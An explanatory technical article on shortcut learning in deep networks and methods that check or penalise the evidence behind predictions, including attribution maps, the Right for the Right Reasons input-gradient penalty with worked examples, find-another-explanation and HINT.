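# Reasonable evidence in deep networks: penalties in the training loss and checks at test time

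## What it means for a prediction to rest on reasonable evidence

A deep neural network learns to classify by adjusting its weights, the many numbers inside it, until the scores it assigns to labelled examples match their labels. The labels do not specify which parts of an input the network should use, so it may correctly identify a duck from its bill or from the lake behind it, and accuracy counts both answers as correct. Researchers have developed two kinds of remedy. A training penalty adds a term to the loss, the quantity that training minimises, that grows when the network relies on the wrong parts of the input. A test-time check leaves the trained network unchanged and judges the evidence behind each prediction at inference, when somebody uses the network on a new input. Both require a definition of reasonable evidence, and the literature contains two that can contradict each other.

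The problem came up in medicine in the mid-1990s, when a large project across several institutions tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks gave the most accurate predictions. Caruana, Lou and colleagues report in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that the networks reached an AUC (the chance that a model ranks a patient who died as higher risk than one who survived) of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a much simpler statistical model. The project still decided not to use the networks on patients. Another method in the comparison produced readable rules, and one of them was that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia.

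The pattern in the data was real. Hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Without it their risk is much higher, so a hospital that used such a model to decide on admission could have sent home people who badly needed a bed. The researchers assumed that the neural networks had picked up the same pattern, although nobody could read it off the weights. They knew several ways to repair the asthma problem, such as removing the feature. What worried them was the chance of similar patterns that nobody had found. Logistic regression had learned the asthma pattern too, but there anyone could see the offending weight and change it. Two decades later Caruana and colleagues fitted a readable model to 14,199 patients from one of the old datasets and found asthma lowering the risk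 once more, this time alongside chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, retell the story with readmission to hospital as the thing predicted; it was death.)

Whether the asthma pattern counts as an error depends on how the prediction is used. AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a conference abstract, calls learning it "not necessarily right or wrong" and gives the example of an insurance company. An insurer that wants to forecast deaths under current medical practice has good reason to keep the pattern, but a hospital that is about to change treatment based on the forecast has to remove it.

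### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no lasting connection with it. Asthma is a shortcut because it is associated with survival only as long as hospitals treat asthmatics aggressively, and the model was meant to help hospitals decide how to treat them.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut more operationally, as a feature that helps on test data drawn from the same distribution as the training data but fails on data that differ systematically from it. Ordinary overfitting is different because it already lowers accuracy on a normal test set. In the paper's toy example, a small network learned to classify images of stars and moons. In the training images, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network learned to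 use position, so it did well on new images with the same layout but fell to random guessing once the researchers broke the link between position and shape. Shape, position and the number of white pixels all solve the original task, so no number of test images with the same layout can distinguish between them, and a person has to decide that shape is the intended rule.

The same thing happens outside toy problems. Geirhos and colleagues cite classifiers that recognise cows on grass but miss them on a beach, and a pneumonia detector for X-rays that did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals. The detector had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scans, and based its predictions largely on that hospital's pneumonia rate. Larger datasets do not reliably remove these correlations, since cows stand on grass in large photo collections too.

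### How an attribution map estimates the evidence

Testing on different data can expose a shortcut, but only if someone thinks to vary the right thing. The methods in this field try to examine the evidence directly. An attribution map assigns an importance to each pixel, region or word of an input for one prediction. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes it as a vector that distributes credit for the prediction among the input's features. Evidence here means the parts of an input that a network relied on for a given class score, as estimated by an attribution map. It depends on the class, because the same photograph has evidence for "duck" and other evidence for "goose", and on the method, because different methods produce different maps.

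The simplest map is the input gradient. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, begin with a linear classifier, whose score for class $c$ on image $I$ is $S_c(I) = w_c^T I + b_c$, so the size of each weight gives the importance of its pixel. A deep network is highly nonlinear, but near a given image $I_0$ a linear function approximates its score, with weights equal to the derivative $\partial S_c / \partial I$ at $I_0$. Backpropagation, the algorithm used to compute derivatives in training, gives all these weights in a single backward pass. For a colour image, the map keeps the largest absolute value across the colour channels. The map measures sensitivity, so a high value marks a pixel where a small change would move the score a lot. But Ross and colleagues note that gradients can be uninformatively small when an input lies far from the boundary between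 classes.

Grad-CAM works on a deeper layer of the network. A convolutional network, the standard design for images, computes a stack of feature maps, each a coarse grid that records where in the image some learned pattern occurs. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, take the last convolutional layer and compute how the score $y^c$ for class $c$ changes with every cell of every feature map $A^k$. Averaging over the $Z$ cells of one feature map gives that map a single weight, and the attribution map is the weighted sum of all of them with negative values set to zero:

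$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big).$$

Grad-CAM sets negative values to zero, so its map keeps only the regions that support the class. The map is coarse (14 by 14 cells for the VGG network), so it can locate a cat but not show whether the stripes or the ears mattered.

Excitation backprop, from Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*, dispenses with sensitivity and passes a fixed amount of probability down through the network. All of it can start at the output unit for the chosen class. Each unit $a_i$ then divides its share among the units $a_j$ that feed it, in proportion to their activation $\hat a_j$ times the connecting weight $w_{ji}$, and units with negative weights receive nothing:

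$$P(a_j \mid a_i) = Z_i\,\hat a_j\,w_{ji} \ \text{ if } w_{ji} \ge 0, \quad \text{otherwise } 0.$$

$Z_i$ makes the shares add up to one. A unit's total is the sum of what it receives from above, and summing these totals across the channels of a layer gives the map. For an image with an elephant and a zebra, the plain map for "elephant" also highlights the zebra. Zhang and colleagues therefore add a contrastive version. They create an imaginary "non-elephant" unit by reversing the signs of the weights, subtract its map from the plain one, and keep only the positive values.

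These are three different quantities, and we have no reason to expect them to coincide. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They conclude that every attribution method makes assumptions. A claim that a network used bad evidence therefore depends partly on the method that produced the attribution map.

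### Faithfulness and plausibility

A map can have two unrelated qualities: faithfulness, which is how well it reflects what the network computes, and plausibility, which is how well it matches what people think should matter. A procedure that drew the outline of the bird on every photograph would score high on plausibility but reveal nothing about the network.

Selvaraju and colleagues tested the faithfulness of Grad-CAM against occlusion, which covers one patch of the image at a time and records how much the class score changes. Over 2,510 photographs, the rank correlation with the occlusion results was 0.254 for Grad-CAM, 0.220 for contrastive excitation backprop, and 0.168 for guided backpropagation, a variant of the input gradient. Grad-CAM's correlation was the highest of the three but still low for a tool that is supposed to identify the evidence, though occlusion is only one possible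 way to measure faithfulness. They also compared Grad-CAM maps, for a network that answers questions about pictures, with records of where people looked to answer the same questions. That comparison measures plausibility, and the correlation was 0.136.

An implausible map may be the most useful kind, because it can expose a fault in the classifier. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a classifier to tell doctors from nurses on pictures from an image search engine, where 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. Grad-CAM highlighted faces and hairstyles, which are poor evidence of a profession, and this explained why the classifier mistook female doctors for nurses. The researchers would have missed the fault if they had preferred maps that look sensible. After they added male nurses and female doctors to the training set, test accuracy rose from 82% to 90%.

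### Overinterpretation: confident predictions from 5% of an image

Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, tested how far a network's evidence can depart from anything a person would recognise. They used CIFAR-10, a benchmark of tiny photographs in ten classes such as airplane, ship and bird. Starting from a full image, they masked pixels step by step, each time choosing the pixel whose removal least reduced the network's confidence in its predicted class. They stopped when 5% of the pixels remained and set the other 95% to zero. In an image of 32 by 32 pixels, that leaves about 50 scattered dots. As a control, they kept a random 5%. The table gives the results for three common network designs, all trained on full images.

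| Network | Accuracy, full images | Accuracy, selected 5% | Accuracy, random 5% | Average rise in confidence on the selected 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.5% | 92.5% | 10.0% | 0.035 |
| ResNet18 | 95.2% | 94.8% | 10.1% | 0.016 |
| VGG16 | 93.7% | 93.3% | 10.0% | 0.012 |

Removing 95% of each image barely changed the networks' accuracy and made them slightly more confident on average. Four people who tried to classify what remained got 19.2% right, compared with roughly 94% for people shown full images. Carter and colleagues call this overinterpretation, meaning that the classifier finds strong evidence for a class in regions that contain nothing meaningful to a person.

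To test whether the networks were merely overconfident on strange inputs, the researchers trained new networks on only the selected 5% of each training image. These reached between 92.5% and 95.0% accuracy on test images reduced in the same way, which suggests that the selected pixels carry real statistical patterns of the benchmark. However, a trained network had chosen the pixels, in the test images too, to preserve its own prediction, so the choice of pixels may itself carry part of the answer. One ResNet18 also classified the subsets selected with it at 94.8% accuracy, while a second ResNet18 trained on the same full images reached only 25.8% on them. And pixels that suffice for a prediction are not necessarily the ones the network used when it had the whole image. The experiment shows that networks can be certain on evidence that people cannot read, but it gives weaker support for the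 claim that they ordinarily rely on such evidence.

On ImageNet, a far larger collection of ordinary photographs, the Inception v3 network needed on average 9% of an image to reach 90% confidence. These sufficient pixels clustered at the borders, while the object usually sits near the centre. For a pizza they traced the plate and the table, and for a traffic light they lay in the sky. On CIFAR-10, the sufficient subsets were consistently larger for images the network classified correctly than for those it misclassified, even though it was less confident on the misclassified images. The size of the subset therefore gave some information about whether the answer was right, which is relevant to test-time checks.

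Carter and colleagues warn designers of attribution methods that if a network relies on meaningless dots, a faithful map has to show them. A method tuned to produce maps that people like will instead persuade them that the network behaves as intended.

### Two standards: conformity and coherence

Suppose the map is faithful. The evidence still needs something to measure it against, and here the literature divides.

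Conformity is agreement with a prior mask, in which a person or a machine has marked which parts of an input should or should not matter. The idea comes from Ross and colleagues, who consider a model right for the right reasons if its implicit rules "generalize well and conform to domain experts' knowledge about the problem". Their mask has a 1 for every part of an input that should be irrelevant and a 0 elsewhere. Let $a_d$ be the mask's value at part $d$ and $m_d$ the importance of that part on the attribution map, scaled so that the importances are non-negative and add up to one. The sum $\sum_d a_d m_d$ is the share of the evidence that lies on parts that should be irrelevant, and the closer it is to zero, the better the evidence conforms. The mask captures only half of the quoted definition, because it cannot show whether the rules generalise.

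*Guided Zoom* (Bargal, Zunino et al., 2019) defines the right reasons for a prediction as reasons "coherent with those used to make similar correct decisions at training time". Checking coherence requires a reference pool that stores the evidence and class for every training example the network classified correctly. Evidence for class $c$ in a new input is coherent to the extent that it resembles the stored evidence for $c$. The definition does not specify how to measure resemblance, and the result depends heavily on that choice.

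Conformity concerns where the evidence lies in a particular input, while coherence concerns how the evidence compares with past cases. Only conformity requires someone to supply extra annotation, because the training set's labels are enough supervision for coherence.

Both definitions compare a map with a reference, and neither requires a causal link between the highlighted feature and the label, one that would still hold if circumstances changed. The maps don't establish such a link either, since most attribution methods compute associations, which become causal only under assumptions that, as Sarpong and Commey observe, researchers rarely state. The pneumonia model shows why this matters. A doctor who filled in a mask would probably mark asthma as relevant because it raises the danger. A mask shows that a feature matters but not whether it raises or lowers the risk, so evidence from asthma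 would conform. It would also be coherent, because asthmatic patients in the training data did survive more often. The model would therefore meet both definitions even though it endangers asthmatic patients.

### A waterbird classifier in four cases

An invented example shows how the standards can give different results. A network sorts photographs into waterbirds and land birds, and every waterbird in the training set has water behind it. An annotator has outlined the bird in each photograph, including new ones, and the prior mask marks everything outside the outline as irrelevant. The reference pool for "waterbird" holds patches from the network's correct training decisions. Many patches show bills and webbed feet, and many show open water.

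In a picture of a duck on a pond, the map might be concentrated on the duck's bill. The bill lies inside the outline and the pool contains many similar bills, so the evidence passes both standards. In a picture of a gull in a car park, the map might instead fall on a lens flare in the corner. The flare is outside the outline and resembles nothing in the pool. This evidence fails both standards even though the label "waterbird" is correct, because the standards assess the evidence and not the label.

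Conformity and coherence can disagree. For example, a photograph might show a duck flying directly overhead, with the map highlighting its webbed feet. The feet are excellent evidence, and they conform. But they fail on coherence, because all the training photographs show birds from the side and the pool contains no feet from that angle. A check based on coherence alone would mark this sound prediction as untrustworthy because its evidence is unfamiliar.

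Finally, suppose a crow sits on a fence by a lake. The network labels it a waterbird, and the map covers the lake. This evidence does not conform, because the water lies outside the outline. It is coherent, though, because the pool contains plenty of open water from training photographs that the network labeled correctly. Admitting only correct decisions to the pool excludes the evidence behind wrong answers, but not a shortcut that gave the right answer throughout the training set.

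Even evidence that passes both standards can be a shortcut. If ornithologists had put metal leg rings only on the waterbirds, a map centred on the ring would lie inside the outline and match the pool.

### Where each standard enters

Researchers usually enforce conformity through the training loss, because annotators can mark training images in advance but not the new images a network receives in use. Ross and colleagues, for example, penalise input gradients in the masked regions during training. Coherence is usually checked at inference, because collecting evidence from correct decisions requires a network that already makes them. Guided Zoom compares the evidence for each of the highest-scoring classes with a pool of such evidence. Each criterion could also be applied at the other stage. A segmentation model, which outlines objects automatically, could provide masks for new photographs,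 and a check at inference could then reject the prediction for the crow by the lake. A training loss could reward maps that resemble the evidence behind earlier correct decisions for the same class.

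## Penalising wrong evidence in the loss: Right for the Right Reasons

A training loss can enforce conformity only if the attribution map is differentiable and fast to compute, because training requires a new map for every example each time the weights change. LIME, a leading explanation method in 2017, perturbs an input many times and fits a simple linear model to the network's responses. On a laptop, using small images of digits, Ross and colleagues measured 1.54 seconds per explanation for LIME and 0.000045 seconds for the input gradient. For 60,000 training images, each pass through the data would take about 26 hours with LIME and 3 seconds with the input gradient. Ross and colleagues built their penalty on the input gradient.

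The loss they minimise has three terms:

$$L = \underbrace{-\sum_{n}\sum_{k} y_{nk}\log \hat y_{nk}}_{\text{right answers}} \;+\; \underbrace{\lambda_1 \sum_{n}\sum_{d}\Big(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_{k}\log \hat y_{nk}\Big)^2}_{\text{right reasons}} \;+\; \underbrace{\lambda_2\sum_i \theta_i^2}_{\text{weight decay}}$$

The index $n$ runs over training examples, $d$ over input features such as pixels, $k$ over classes and $i$ over the network's weights $\theta_i$. The label $y_{nk}$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and $\hat y_{nk}$ is the probability the network assigns to class $k$.

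The first term is the cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers. Only the correct class contributes, so the loss for an example is 0.105 if the network gives the right answer a probability of 0.9, and 2.303 if it gives it a probability of 0.1. The third term, also standard, keeps the weights small. Ross and colleagues set $\lambda_2$ to 0.0001 throughout.

The second term is the training penalty. The prior mask $A$ has a 1 wherever feature $d$ should be irrelevant to example $n$. For each masked feature, the term squares the derivative of the summed log probabilities, so sensitivity in either direction is penalised equally. Ross and colleagues used log probabilities because they worked best in practice. The gradient of the log probability is more even than the gradient of the probability, which is large near the boundary between classes and small elsewhere.

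An example without annotations gets a row of zeros in $A$, and the model trains on it in the ordinary way. If $A$ contains only ones, the penalty discourages sensitivity to every feature, much like a method that Drucker and Le Cun proposed in 1992 to improve generalisation. If $A$ contains both zeros and ones, the penalty discourages particular rules.

Unlike the measure of conformity in the previous section, the penalty depends on the raw size of the gradients on masked parts, not their share of the total. A network can therefore reduce the penalty by shifting its sensitivity to permitted features or by becoming less sensitive to everything. Only the cross-entropy counteracts the second option, since a network that ignores its input cannot classify.

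The right gradient for an irrelevant feature is zero everywhere. Ross and colleagues could instead have rewarded large gradients on the relevant parts, but nobody knows in advance how large those should be, and far from the decision boundary they should be small even for a feature that matters. The drawback of the penalty is that the mask only rules evidence out, so the network can still use anything outside it, including a second shortcut that the annotator missed.

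Right for the Right Reasons uses a soft penalty instead of deleting the masked features, because even human annotations can be imprecise. The network can still use a wrongly masked feature if it helps enough in predicting the labels. Each example has its own row in $A$, because in a nonlinear model many features matter only in particular examples. Masks are hard to write when individual features mean little to a person, as with pixels or the numbers in a word embedding.

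### A model with two features

A logistic model with a genuine feature $x_1$ and a decoy $x_2$ is small enough to work through by hand. It gives the first of two classes the probability $p = \sigma(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2)$, where $\sigma$ maps any score to a value between 0 and 1. If the decoy equals the genuine feature in every training example, the cross-entropy depends only on the sum $w_1 + w_2$, so it is the same whether the model uses the genuine feature or the decoy. Weight decay favours splitting the sum equally, for example $w_1 = w_2 = 2$, which leaves half the weight on the decoy. For an input with $x_1 = x_2 = 0.55$, this model's score is 2.2 and $p$ is 0.9. If the decoy changes sign after training, the score drops to 0 and $p$ to 0.5.

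Now mask the decoy. The derivative of $\log p$ with respect to $x_2$ is $(1-p)w_2$, and the derivative of $\log(1-p)$ is $-p\,w_2$. Their sum is $(1-2p)w_2$, so the penalty for this example, before multiplying by $\lambda_1$, is

$$(1-2p)^2\,w_2^2 .$$

With $w_2 = 2$ and $p = 0.9$, the penalty is 2.56. Ross and colleagues also tried a version that uses only the log probability of the predicted class. When the predicted class is the first, that penalty is $(1-p)^2 w_2^2$, which gives 0.04 for the same values. The table compares the two penalties for $w_2 = 2$ and shows the slope of $p$ itself in the last column.

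| $p$ | Penalty, summed over classes | Penalty, predicted class only | Change in $p$ per unit of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| 0.9 | 2.56 | 0.04 | 0.18 |
| 0.99 | 3.84 | 0.0004 | 0.02 |

The summed penalty is strongest on confident predictions. This is useful because a network is confident about most of its training examples by the end of training, and the predicted-class version would hardly affect those examples. But the summed penalty vanishes at $p = 0.5$, where the decoy has the greatest influence on the probability. This does little harm in a logistic model, because all examples share the single weight $w_2$ and the penalty on the confident ones shrinks it. A deep network can have different gradients in different places, so it could in principle stay sensitive to a masked feature near the boundary. With three or more classes, the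 classes' contributions can also cancel at other probabilities. Ross and colleagues found the two versions comparable and the summed one slightly more stable. They tentatively attributed the difference to discontinuities in the predicted-class version near the decision boundary.

For the model with two equal weights, the penalty distinguishes between solutions that have the same cross-entropy. Weights of 4 and 0 fit the training data exactly as well as 2 and 2, but their penalty is zero, and a decoy that changes sign no longer affects the prediction.

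### A derivative of a derivative

Training has to know how the penalty changes with each weight. The penalty already contains a derivative with respect to the input, so this requires differentiating a second time. In the logistic model the result is

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial w_2}\,(1-2p)^2w_2^2 \;=\; 2w_2(1-2p)^2 \;-\; 4w_2^2(1-2p)\,p(1-p)\,x_2 .$$

The first part shrinks the decoy's weight $w_2$ directly. The second arises because $p$ also depends on $w_2$, and it lowers the penalty by making the prediction less confident. At the values above, the two parts are 2.56 and 0.63. Only the second part has an equivalent for the genuine feature's weight $w_1$, so the penalty also pushes $w_1$ down, about a fifth as hard as $w_2$. This effect on $w_1$ is proportional to $w_2^2$, so it disappears once $w_2$ reaches zero, and the cross-entropy can then increase $w_1$ again.

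In a deep network, software does the same calculation by backpropagating twice. Etmann (2019), in *A Closer Look at Double Backpropagation*, describes this as ordinary backpropagation through a network of twice the depth, made by joining the forward pass, which computes the prediction, to the backward pass, which computes the input gradient. He counts the linear operations, in which a layer applies its weights. These usually take most of the computing time. A network of $L$ layers needs $2L-1$ of them per training step without a penalty. With a penalty, it needs $4L-1$ if the penalised gradient is that of the loss itself, because training can reuse some intermediate values, and $5L-2$ otherwise. The penalty of Ross and colleagues uses the gradient of summed log probabilities, which are not the loss, so it needs $5L-2$. For 16 layers, that is 78 operations, compared with 31 without a penalty.

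The measured overhead is higher. Zhang, Williams and Toni (2023), in *Targeted Activation Penalties Help CNNs Ignore Spurious Signals*, measured training speed and memory use with the penalty on standard image networks, using batches of 16 images of 224 by 224 pixels. On VGG-16, the penalty slowed training from 12.1 to 2.6 steps per second and raised memory use from 4.4 to 9.7 gigabytes. On ResNet-18, it slowed training from 38.5 to 12.5 steps per second but raised memory use only from 2.5 to 3.2 gigabytes. This overhead is one reason some later penalties avoid second derivatives.

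Most of these networks use ReLU, a function that leaves positive values unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. Etmann explains why a second differentiation still gives training a useful signal, even though ReLU's second derivative is zero almost everywhere. A ReLU network divides the input space into regions, and within each region the scores before the final conversion to probabilities are a linear function of the input. The slope of that function is constant within a region, but it depends on the network's weights, so gradient descent can reduce it by changing them. The slope jumps when a unit switches on or off, which could make training unstable, but averaging over a batch of examples smooths the jumps.

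Limited software support has also been an obstacle to using input-gradient penalties in large models. In *Diffusion Adversarial Post-Training for One-Step Video Generation* (2025), the researchers wanted to apply a similar penalty to a transformer, the design behind most large language models. The penalty requires a second backward pass, which several standard training tools did not support at the time, including FlashAttention, a fast implementation of the transformer's central operation. The researchers instead perturbed the input slightly and penalised the change in the output, which approximates the gradient penalty without a second derivative. Ross and colleagues had avoided perturbations because someone has to work out a sensible way to perturb each kind of data.

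### Three planted shortcuts

Ross and colleagues tested the penalty on three datasets, each with an ambiguity they had built in. They used the same small network throughout, with two hidden layers of 50 and 30 units, and set $\lambda_1$ to 1,000 in most experiments.

Decoy MNIST is the best known of the three. MNIST is a collection of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits, on which this network reached 98% accuracy in training and 96% in testing. The researchers added a grey 4-by-4-pixel square to a randomly chosen corner of every image. In the training images, the square's shade was $255 - 25y$ for digit $y$, so a zero had a white square and a nine had a nearly black one. In the test images, the shade was random. Without the penalty, the network reached 99.6% accuracy in training and 55% in testing. This was still far better than chance, so the network had learned something about the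 digits' shapes, but the square often overrode them. It classified one test image of a 7 as a 3 because of the shade in the corner. When the mask covered the squares and the penalty was on, test accuracy returned to the baseline of about 96%.

The recovery is good evidence because it does not depend on an attribution map. The researchers changed the shortcut and the predictions stayed right. Zhang, Williams and Toni repeated the experiment with a small convolutional network and five random starts. Accuracy dropped sharply without a penalty when they reassigned the shades, but the network trained with the 2017 penalty was as insensitive to the change as one trained on clean digits. (Their results for the same penalty on deeper networks were mixed.)

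The researchers made Iris-Cancer by joining two unrelated tables, so each of its 100 examples combines 30 measurements of a breast tumour with four measurements of an iris flower. The flower's species always matches the tumour's class. Over 350 random splits into training and test data, the network averaged 92% accuracy, which dropped to 81% when the researchers removed the flower measurements from the test data. When they trained the network with a mask over those four features, its accuracy was almost exactly the same with and without them.

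The dataset also gave a small test of whether explanations are faithful to the network. The drop in accuracy shows that the network relied on the flower features. Input gradients highlighted them, while LIME found only one important feature, which came from the tumour data. Ross and colleagues suspect that LIME is unusually poorly suited to tables of continuous numbers, as it works best when it can hide a few meaningful chunks of the input.

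The third dataset tests whether the penalty can steer a network from one valid rule to another. It consists of colour images, five pixels by five, in two classes. In the first class, the four corner pixels all have the same colour and the three pixels in the middle of the top row all have different colours. In the second class, neither is true. Either rule classifies every image correctly, but without the penalty the network learned the corner rule every time the researchers trained it. When they used a mask to penalise reliance on the corners, it switched to the top-row rule. Over a wide range of intermediate penalty strengths and numbers of annotations, it used a mixture of both.

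The switch required about 1,000 annotated examples, or 5% of the dataset. But 50 were enough if the researchers put annotated examples into every minibatch, the group of 256 examples used to compute each training step. If 50 annotations were scattered at random, about half of the minibatches would contain none, and the penalty would have no effect on those steps. So a few annotations can be enough, at least when the mask marks the same four pixels in every image.

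A mask can also reduce or increase the number of labelled examples that training needs. When the researchers penalised the network for using anything except the corners, it reached 95% accuracy with fewer than 100 examples, compared with almost 10,000 without a penalty. Penalising it for using the corners lowered accuracy until the training set was large enough. The researchers guess that the top-row rule is harder to learn, because three pixels can take different colours in 24 ways while the corners can match in only four. A network penalised for using an easier rule may therefore need more data to reach the same accuracy.

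These 2017 results come from very small networks, and in each case the researchers knew exactly which features to mask. The shortcut in Decoy MNIST is a square in a corner, away from the digit, whereas water behind a duck has no fixed position or outline, so somebody has to mark it in each image. The experiments show that the penalty can remove a known shortcut under favourable conditions. Later researchers examined whether it does so in general, or sometimes only shrinks the penalised gradients while the network still uses the shortcut.

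### How strong to make the penalty

Developers usually choose a setting such as $\lambda_1$ by trying several values and keeping the one with the highest accuracy on validation data, examples held back from training. This fails if the validation data share the shortcut. On Decoy MNIST, if the squares were also informative in the validation images, a network that relied on them would score higher, and every increase in $\lambda_1$ that reduced this reliance would lower validation accuracy. In the logistic example, weights of 2 and 2 would score the same as weights of 4 and 0.

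Ross and colleagues recommend raising $\lambda_1$ until the penalty term is about as large as the cross-entropy, a rule that needs no clean data. In their experiment this range also gave the highest test accuracy, and missing it by a factor of ten made little difference. If $\lambda_1$ is far too high, the cross-entropy becomes negligible and the network does no better than guessing. Ross (2018), in *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations*, found a different failure in a two-dimensional toy problem with a penalty on all gradients. When the penalty was much larger than the cross-entropy, training drove the network's gradients to zero in certain places, usually near the edges of the training data.

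The value of 1,000 does not carry over to other settings. Rescaling pixel values from the range 0 to 255 to the range 0 to 1 makes the same network's squared gradients about 65,000 times larger. Zhang, Williams and Toni settled on values between $10^{-7}$ and $10^{-2}$ for the same penalty, and on one set of chest X-rays their values for different networks differed by a factor of 10,000. They selected these values on validation images in which they had changed the link between shortcut and label. This solves the problem of misleading validation data, but developers then need a way to alter the shortcut as well as a mask. If they can alter it, they could also scramble it in the training images and might not need the penalty.

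### Find-another-explanation, for when no mask exists

Often nobody knows what the shortcut is. For this case Ross and colleagues propose a procedure they call find-another-explanation, which builds masks from the network's own evidence. It starts by training a network without a mask and computing its input gradients on the whole training set. For each example it then marks every feature whose gradient is at least a fraction $c$ of the largest one. The researchers often set $c$ to 0.67, which tended to mark between 2% and 5% of the features. These marks become the mask for a second network, which has to find other evidence. The second network's strongest features join the mask for a third, and so on:

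$$A_0 = 0, \qquad A_1 = M_c[\theta_0], \qquad A_2 = A_1 \cup M_c[\theta_1], \;\dots$$

Here $\theta_0$ and $\theta_1$ are the first and second trained networks, and $M_c$ is the marking step. The procedure ends when accuracy drops or the explanations stop changing. Someone who knows the subject then inspects the networks and picks the one whose evidence makes the most sense.

On the toy images, the first network used the corners and the second used the top row. The third was no more accurate than guessing and its gradients were noise, as expected in a dataset with only two good rules. However, its penalty was so strong, with $\lambda_1$ at a million, that the low accuracy alone is weak evidence that no third rule exists. On Iris-Cancer, the first network relied on the flower features and did well in training but poorly in testing. Later networks did slightly worse in training but better in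 testing. On Decoy MNIST, the second network already matched the baseline, although some networks had gone back to using the grey squares by the last round.

The procedure was less conclusive on newsgroup posts, which the network had to classify as being about atheism or Christianity. The first network used some sensible evidence, such as "church" for Christianity, but it also treated "edu", a fragment of e-mail addresses, as a sign of atheism. Later networks used different words, most of them still plausible, and their test accuracy was unstable. This dataset had no planted shortcut, so there was no way to check independently of the explanations which network had the best reasons.

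That is the usual situation for somebody without a mask. On the planted datasets, test accuracy showed which network had avoided the shortcut, but a developer who does not know the shortcut has no such test set and depends on the expert's judgement of the maps. The procedure also penalises whatever evidence the first network used, good or bad, so if the first network relied on the bird, the second might have to rely on the water.

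The procedure can also fail to find rules that exist. In an example from Ross's 2018 thesis, one class has positive values for both of two features and the other has negative values for both. Either feature is enough to separate the classes, but the first network usually learns a diagonal boundary that uses both, much as weight decay split the weights in the logistic model. Both gradients are then large, so the mask covers both features at once, and the second network gets a uniform penalty that does not push it towards a different rule. The 2017 paper had claimed that once the explanations stop changing, the procedure has covered the space of possible models, but the thesis says only that it "may have" done so.

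Ross proposes to train all the networks at the same time and to penalise each pair for having similar input gradients. If $v$ and $w$ are the gradients of two networks for the same example, the extra term is

$$\frac{(v^\top w)^2}{(v^\top v)(w^\top w) + \epsilon},$$

the squared cosine of the angle between them, with a tiny constant $\epsilon$ to avoid division by zero. It is largest when the gradients point in the same or opposite directions and zero when they are at right angles. With two networks on the two-feature example, training produced one vertical boundary and one horizontal boundary, each relying on a single feature.

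## Later training penalties: other explanations, cheaper annotations

Most later methods keep the form of the 2017 loss, with one term for the prediction and a weighted penalty for the evidence. Researchers have varied the explanation that the penalty constrains, because an input gradient is only one estimate of the evidence. They have also looked for reference annotations that take less work than drawing a mask for every image. The smallest change is to replace the input gradient with another attribution map, as Schramowski and colleagues did with Grad-CAM in 2020.

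### HINT: ranking regions as people do

HINT (Human Importance-aware Network Tuning), from 2019, rewards a network for relying on the parts of an input that people use, instead of penalising it for relying on the wrong ones. In *Taking a HINT*, Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues applied it mainly to visual question answering, where a network answers questions about a photograph. Networks often answer from the wording of the question alone. For example, they may answer that bananas are yellow even when the ones in the picture are unripe.

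The standard came from an earlier study in which people saw a question with a blurred photograph and sharpened parts of it until they could answer. The resulting maps cover 40,554 pairs of image and question, about 6% of the dataset. The network, called UpDn, works with regions of the photograph that an object detector proposes. Selvaraju and colleagues gave each region $r$ a human score that compares the average human attention inside it with the average outside it:

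$$s_r = \frac{E_{\text{in}}(r)}{E_{\text{in}}(r)+E_{\text{out}}(r)}.$$

The network's score for the region, $\alpha_r$, is the sum of the derivatives of the correct answer's score with respect to each of the region's features. The researchers used the correct answer even when the network preferred another one, because good evidence for a wrong answer is hard to define.

Human scores lie between 0 and 1 but the network's scores have no fixed range, so HINT compares only their order. Let $S$ contain every pair of regions where people rank $r$ above $r'$ and the network ranks $r'$ above $r$. The loss is

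$$L = \sum_{(r',r)\in S} |\alpha_{r'}-\alpha_r| \;+\; \lambda L_{\text{task}},$$

where $L_{\text{task}}$ is the usual loss for the answers. If people rank a skateboard above the sky but the network scores the skateboard 0.2 and the sky 0.5, the pair adds 0.3 to the loss. It adds nothing once the order is right. Since $\alpha$ is already a gradient, training again needs second derivatives.

Selvaraju and colleagues tested HINT on VQA-CP, a dataset in which the common answers to each type of question differ between training and test. Accuracy rose from 39.5% to 46.7%, a record at the time, and on the standard version of the dataset it rose from 62.9% to 63.4%. The researchers also applied the same ranking loss to the network's attention weights, which set how much each region contributes to later layers. This left accuracy on VQA-CP almost unchanged at 39.4%, probably because the attention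 weights have little effect on the answer. Later layers can ignore a region however much attention it gets, and the attention weights had a rank correlation of only 0.10 with the effect of hiding each region, compared with 0.48 for the gradients.

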